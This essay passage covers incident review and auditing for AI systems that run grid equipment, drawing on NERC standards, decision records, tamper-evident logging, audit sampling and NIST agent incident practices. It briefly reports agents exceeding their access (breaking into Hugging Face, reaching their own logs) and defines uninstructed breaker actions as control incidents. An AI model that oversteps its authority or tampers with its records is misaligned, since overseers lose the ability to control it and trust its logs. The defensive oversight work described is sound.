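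The standard excludes changes with an ordinary cause, such as a drop in the wind, a planned test, or the loss of a line that would disconnect the plant anyway. An "unexpected" event is a large, fast change that the standard doesn't exclude.

The owner has 90 days to find the root cause and work out whether it could affect the owner's other plants. The organisations that run the surrounding grid can also request an analysis if they notice a disturbance and a change in the plant's output. If the analysis shows something needs correcting, the owner has another 60 days to produce a plan or a technical justification for doing nothing.

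| | PRC-004 | PRC-030 |
|---|---|---|
| What starts the review | Protection opens a breaker, or staff do because it failed to | A large, fast change in a plant's output, or a request from the grid's operators |
| What counts as unexpected | Protection that fails to act, acts too slowly or acts unnecessarily | A change with no ordinary cause on the list |
| Who must explain | Owner of the protection equipment | Owner of the plant |
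| First deadline | 120 days to decide whether it misoperated | 90 days to find the root cause |
| Second deadline | 60 days after finding a cause | 60 days after finishing the analysis |
| Minimum time to keep evidence | 12 months | 36 months |

Many plants have an owner and a separate company that operates them. NERC's *Technical Rationale PRC-030-1* (2024) explains that naming both in the standard would have caused accountability and coordination problems, and that the owner is accountable for changes to the plant. The same reasoning suggests that the grid company should be accountable for its assistant, since the operator on shift can't retrain it.

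NERC's board adopted PRC-030 in October 2024. Certrec's *PRC-030-1* reports that the American energy regulator has approved it, and Certrec's *IBR Compliance Roadmap* gives 1 October 2026 as the date it took effect.

Neither standard would cover the busbar split, because it is a switching action and not a protection operation. If the split overloaded a line and protection then correctly disconnected it, the owner could finish its PRC-004 review without asking why the busbars were split.

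It is less clear whether PRC-030 covers an AI system that runs a power plant. Suppose the system controls a 300-megawatt battery and cuts its output by 60 megawatts in two seconds because it misread a price. The change is large and fast enough for PRC-030, but the standard excludes "resource dispatch", and the owner could argue that the software was dispatching the battery. A regulator who wanted explanations for such decisions would need a rule that clearly covers them.

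### What to record

Investigators can meet these deadlines only if the data exist. According to pv magazine, PRC-030 builds on PRC-028, which requires inverter-based plants to collect data. HSI's *What You Need to Know About PRC-028-1* lists a time-stamped sequence of events among the required records.

An AI system needs a fuller record because the order of events doesn't show why it chose one action over another. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), an organisation should be able to establish who authorised each action its systems take, what information the action was based on, what check it had to pass and what it cost. The book adds that this is possible only if someone has already built a way to record these details.

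For the substation assistant, a usable decision record might look like this.

| Item | Entry for the busbar split | What an investigator can check |
|---|---|---|
| Readings, with times | Overloaded line 660 MW at 19:02; all neighbouring meters | Whether the meters agreed |
| Equipment facts and forecasts | Line 7 on busbar A; the 18:30 wind forecast | Whether the assistant relied on something false |
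| Software version and settings | Version 4.2, trained in March | Whether the same version gives the same answer again |
| Options and their scores | Split 90; shift generation 84 | Whether it considered the usual remedy |
| Predictions | 540 MW after the split, give or take 25 | Whether the prediction was accurate |
| Results of separate checks | 585 MW after the worst further loss | Whether the evidence justified going ahead |
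| What the operator saw and first chose | One screen of results; she would have shifted generation | Whether she had a fair chance to object |
| Authority and action | Operator approved at 19:06; breaker opened at 19:07 | Who decided, and whether the order was right |
| Outcome | 543 MW at 19:10 | Whether the action worked |

*Governance, Accountability, and Regulatory Compliance of AI-Driven Autonomous Drilling Control Systems* (Hnatushenko, Khomenko and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar record for software that steers oil, gas and geothermal drilling. Its "drillable black box" would store the inputs, the chosen action and up to three rejected alternatives, with a confidence score for each. It would also store any human override and how long the person took to make it. Regulators could inspect the log, with no exemption for trade secrets, on the grounds that it contains inputs, outputs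 and scores but not the model itself.

The drilling software acts every 200 milliseconds, and Hnatushenko and colleagues think keeping data from every cycle of a job lasting several weeks would take petabytes (millions of gigabytes). They would therefore hold only the last 60 seconds of data and save it permanently when something unusual happens, such as a pressure spike, an override or a drop in the software's confidence.

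That estimate looks much too high for most control systems. Four weeks at five cycles a second is about 12 million cycles. At 10 kilobytes per cycle, enough for more than a thousand numbers, the record would take up about 120 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. A one-petabyte record would require about 83 megabytes per cycle. Detailed vibration data could take much more space, but an owner could save it only around unusual events and still keep a compact record of every decision.

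A log that keeps only unusual events omits errors that looked ordinary and prevents auditors from later checking a random sample of all decisions.

Records for language-model agents need extra entries. *A-CPES* (2026), a framework for AI agents in energy systems, points out that an agent's reach, tools and chain of delegation form while it is running. The owner can't look them up in a design document afterwards, so the record has to include which agent gave each task to which other agent, and with what permissions.

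The record should also show which tools the agent used. *Agentic AI Systems in Electrical Power Systems Engineering* (2025) describes an agent that lists equipment and prices for engineering bids. The agent could search an internal database but didn't use it to find the price of certain circuit breakers. According to the paper, an audit of the agent's logs could have traced the omission, while a person reviewing the work could have caught it immediately. A log of tool use would show that the agent never made the search, but might not show why.

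### Keeping the record out of reach

If an AI system controls its own log, the fault that caused a bad decision can also corrupt the record of it. An agent may also reach systems its owner never meant it to reach, as OpenAI agents did when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and those systems could include the agent's own log.

TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion article by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, recommends treating an agent's account of itself as a claim, not as evidence. Better evidence comes from the logs of the systems the agent acts on. At the substation, the breaker's controller would store the time the breaker opened, and the simulator would store its results. If all the clocks agree, an investigator can compare these records with the assistant's log. If the assistant's log has the breaker opening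 at 19:07, after the approval, but the controller has 19:05, the investigator knows that something is wrong.

The owner can also make tampering visible. Software can add a short code to each entry, calculated from that entry and the previous code, so that if an old entry is changed, every later code no longer matches. The owner then has to keep a copy of the latest code somewhere the AI system can't write to.

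Owners must also keep records long enough for someone to discover the problem. According to TechRadar, a false tip that an Anthropic model sent to police in Philadelphia went undetected for 72 days, and OpenAI took 84 days to notify Australia of a breach. An owner who deleted logs after 60 days would have had none to examine in either case. The 36 months in PRC-030 is a safer retention period.

### Finding the cause

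Suppose the operator approved the split but the line then carried 630 megawatts, not the predicted 540. With the record above, an investigator could work through the possible faults in order:

1. The stored readings from 19:02 agree with those of neighbouring meters, so the overload was real.
2. The stored version of the assistant, given the same inputs, recommends the split again. A passing glitch is therefore unlikely.
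3. The simulator, given the same inputs, also predicts 540 megawatts. The assistant and the simulator share an error, or both are right and the grid was not as described.
4. An engineer compares the stored equipment facts with the substation and finds line 7 on busbar B. A crew had moved it, and nobody had updated the grid records.
5. With that fact corrected, the simulator predicts 630 megawatts and the assistant recommends shifting generation.

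The cause was a wrong record, so retraining the assistant would not have helped. The owner should now check the records for its other substations, which both NERC standards would require if they covered this case.

The second step is less reliable for language models because their output varies between runs. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants in a NIST workshop also raised this problem. An investigator can rerun the agent many times, but if it repeats the bad action in 3 of 100 runs, she learns roughly how often it fails and not why it failed that evening.

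Japan AISI, the country's AI safety institute, warns that existing incident response doesn't adequately deal with decisions whose rationale nobody can observe. When investigators can't find the cause of a decision, they may also be unable to tell how far the problem extends, and owners might then suspend far more than necessary. A grid company that can't tell whether one meter or the whole model was at fault may have to switch off its assistant at all 40 substations.

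### Auditing decisions that surprised nobody

Investigations start after something has visibly gone wrong. To find other errors, an owner has to audit decisions that seemed fine, and a natural place to start is every case where the assistant and the operator disagreed. With the earlier figures, that review could catch 95 of the assistant's 100 errors in 10,000 decisions if the operator's errors were independent, but only 10 if the operator shared 90 of those errors.

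A random sample of the decisions on which they agreed can reveal whether the errors are shared or independent. If the errors are shared, 9,580 agreements contain 90 errors, so a sample of 500 should contain about five. An auditor who finds five can estimate the total as 5 ÷ 500 × 9,580, or about 96. If the errors are independent, the agreements contain only five errors, and a sample of 500 would probably contain none.

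The sample of cases the auditor reads has to be random. If the assistant or the operator chooses the cases, or knows in advance which ones the auditor will read, the sample may look better than everyday practice. The auditor also needs information the operator didn't have, such as later meter readings, or she will repeat any mistakes the operator and the assistant both made.

Rare conditions need a larger share of the audit sample than their share of all decisions. If storms account for 2 per cent of decisions, a random sample of 500 will include about ten made in storms. Even if all ten are sound, the assistant could be wrong in about a quarter of its storm decisions. The owner could audit every storm decision and a small fraction of the rest, then weight the results to estimate the overall error rate.

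### Thirty thousand clean decisions

An owner may want to show that serious errors are extremely rare. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* randomly chosen decisions contain no errors is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

For 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below *p*, this chance must be no more than 5 per cent. Solving for *n* gives

*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 / *p*

To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 decision in 10,000 is wrong, an auditor must check about 30,000 decisions and find no errors. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If she finds one error, she must check about 47,400 decisions in total.

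At ten minutes each, checking 30,000 decisions takes 5,000 hours, or about three people working for a year. Software can do much of the checking if it can simulate each action. But a control room that receives 30 recommendations a day would need almost three years to produce that many decisions, and retraining the assistant each winter would restart the count. The owner then has to rely partly on simulated cases, which don't test the simulator itself for errors.

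A cooling system that acts every five minutes makes 30,000 decisions in about 104 days, so they may all come from one summer. They also aren't independent, because a meter that breaks for an hour can spoil 12 in a row. For both reasons, they are weaker evidence than 30,000 independent decisions spread over a year.

Auditors miss errors too. An auditor who notices only 80 per cent of errors needs about 37,500 apparently clean decisions to support the same claim. The owner can measure that percentage by slipping known errors into the sample.

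Hnatushenko and colleagues would add an independent audit of the software itself at least every six months. The auditor would map how the drilling system responds to different inputs, or build a simpler model that imitates it, and check that the system takes no unsafe action in the conditions it was certified for. The audit can test dangerous situations that haven't happened yet. But a simpler model may leave out the response that matters, so running the real software on many test cases is the stronger method.

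### American practices for incidents with AI agents

On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which gives advice on investigating AI agents that act without authority. It uses the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" because a recent executive order tells federal agencies to do so, as ExecutiveGov explains. The document sets out ten voluntary practices, mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. The practices "may also apply" to organisations that use such agents, so a typical grid company is not its main audience.

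The agencies define a control incident as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures meant to limit their task or keep people in charge. A near-miss is an occurrence that could foreseeably have become a control incident. If an attacker used hidden instructions to trick the agent into an action, the agencies treat that action as instructed and not as the primary cause of a control incident.

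Suppose the substation's owner installs an agent that must ask before it moves a breaker. If the agent splits the busbars without asking, that could be a control incident even if the split works, because the agencies give unauthorised use of physical actuators as an example. If separate software blocks the attempt, it could be a near-miss. But if the agent asks, the operator approves and the split blacks out a hospital, there is no control incident, because the agent stayed within its authority. Since the definition covers permission and not whether the decision was sound, an owner who adopts it still needs another trigger for reviewing bad decisions.

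Several of the practices would still be useful in a control room. According to a summary in the National Law Review, the agencies want organisations to:

- keep time-stamped logs that resist tampering and allow investigators to reconstruct what the agent did, including actions the controls rejected
- prevent agents from reaching the logs or the monitoring software
- have people verify key facts, and cross-check with models from outside the family that caused the incident
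- look for the same failure in similar agents
- confirm, for instance by replaying the incident, that the strengthened controls would have caught it

The TechRadar article objects that the document neglects the victims. By its author's count, about half of the roughly 30 incidents that AI companies disclosed between July and October 2026 reached an outside party. None of the victims he names was training or evaluating an agent at the time. He also criticizes the recommended monitoring for omitting the accounts and permissions through which an agent acts. He works for a company that sells security services, but the objection is relevant to infrastructure owners, who are more likely to use such agents or be harmed by them than to train them.

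NIST may address more of their needs later. It plans to update its general guidance on incident response, according to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), announced on 2 November. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one possible part of the update would cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. That part would fit the hospital example better than the definition of a control incident does.

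### Liability and the burden of proof

People who lose money or are injured because of a bad decision may sue, but they usually can't see inside the software. According to Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the European Union's Product Liability Directive requires courts to presume that an AI system caused the harm if its technical complexity makes it excessively difficult for the victim to explain how. The developer can rebut the presumption with evidence such as logs.

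This kind of presumption gives suppliers a strong reason to keep good records, since a supplier without them might lose a case it deserved to win. However, the grid company may hold the logs, so the supplier would want its contract to give it access to them.

American courts often decide whether someone was negligent with the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge. A party is negligent if it omits a precaution and

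*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* is the probability of the harm and *L* is the size of the loss. Suppose it costs £200 to simulate an unfamiliar switching action, and skipping the simulation leads to a £10 million loss once in 10,000 times. The expected loss is £1,000, so an owner who skips the simulation is negligent.

Htin argues that the formula fails when a person has to verify something she can't perceive. If a hospital buys an AI system because it detects tumours that doctors can't see, asking a doctor to verify its findings makes the burden almost infinite. A grid operator is better placed because she can simulate the split without following the assistant's reasoning. She is in the doctor's position only when she has no way to check for an error, for example when it is in a grid record that the simulator also uses.

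### Blaming the person in the loop

The person who approved the action is the easiest to blame. Htin calls the human overseer a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for a badly designed system. His main example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The software misclassified the pedestrian, and the safety driver was streaming a television programme. Uber settled with the victim's family, while prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

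The driver in that case had stopped watching the road, so blaming her was not entirely unfair. But Htin points out that people who passively monitor a mostly reliable system tend to stop paying attention, and the company had given her that job. An operator who studied the evidence for the split and still approved it would have a much better defence. She could still be blamed for ignoring the assistant if she refused and the line failed, or for trusting it if she approved and the hospital lost power.

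Hnatushenko and colleagues propose dividing liability in advance. The firm running the drilling rig would answer for safe limits, an emergency stop and a fallback plan. The software supplier would answer for training data and testing. The company that connects the software to the rig would answer for the sensors and the handover between software and people. If the software caused harm in the conditions it was certified for, a court would presume that the supplier or the connecting company was liable. Outside those conditions, it would presume that the firm running the rig should have intervened.

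This is clearer than arguing after a blackout, but it would give the supplier a motive to define the certified conditions narrowly. A grid company could hardly have intervened if each reading was normal and only the combination was unfamiliar. It would be fairer to apply the second presumption only if the system had warned the operator that conditions were outside its range and left enough time to act.

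A court or an owner can also test whether the operator could reasonably have caught the error. They can show other operators the same screen and give them the same time to decide, mixing the case with ordinary ones so that they don't know it ended badly. If nine out of ten also approve the split, disciplining the original operator will prevent nothing, and the owner should change the screen, the checks or the assistant. The test is possible only if the decision record includes what the original operator saw and when.
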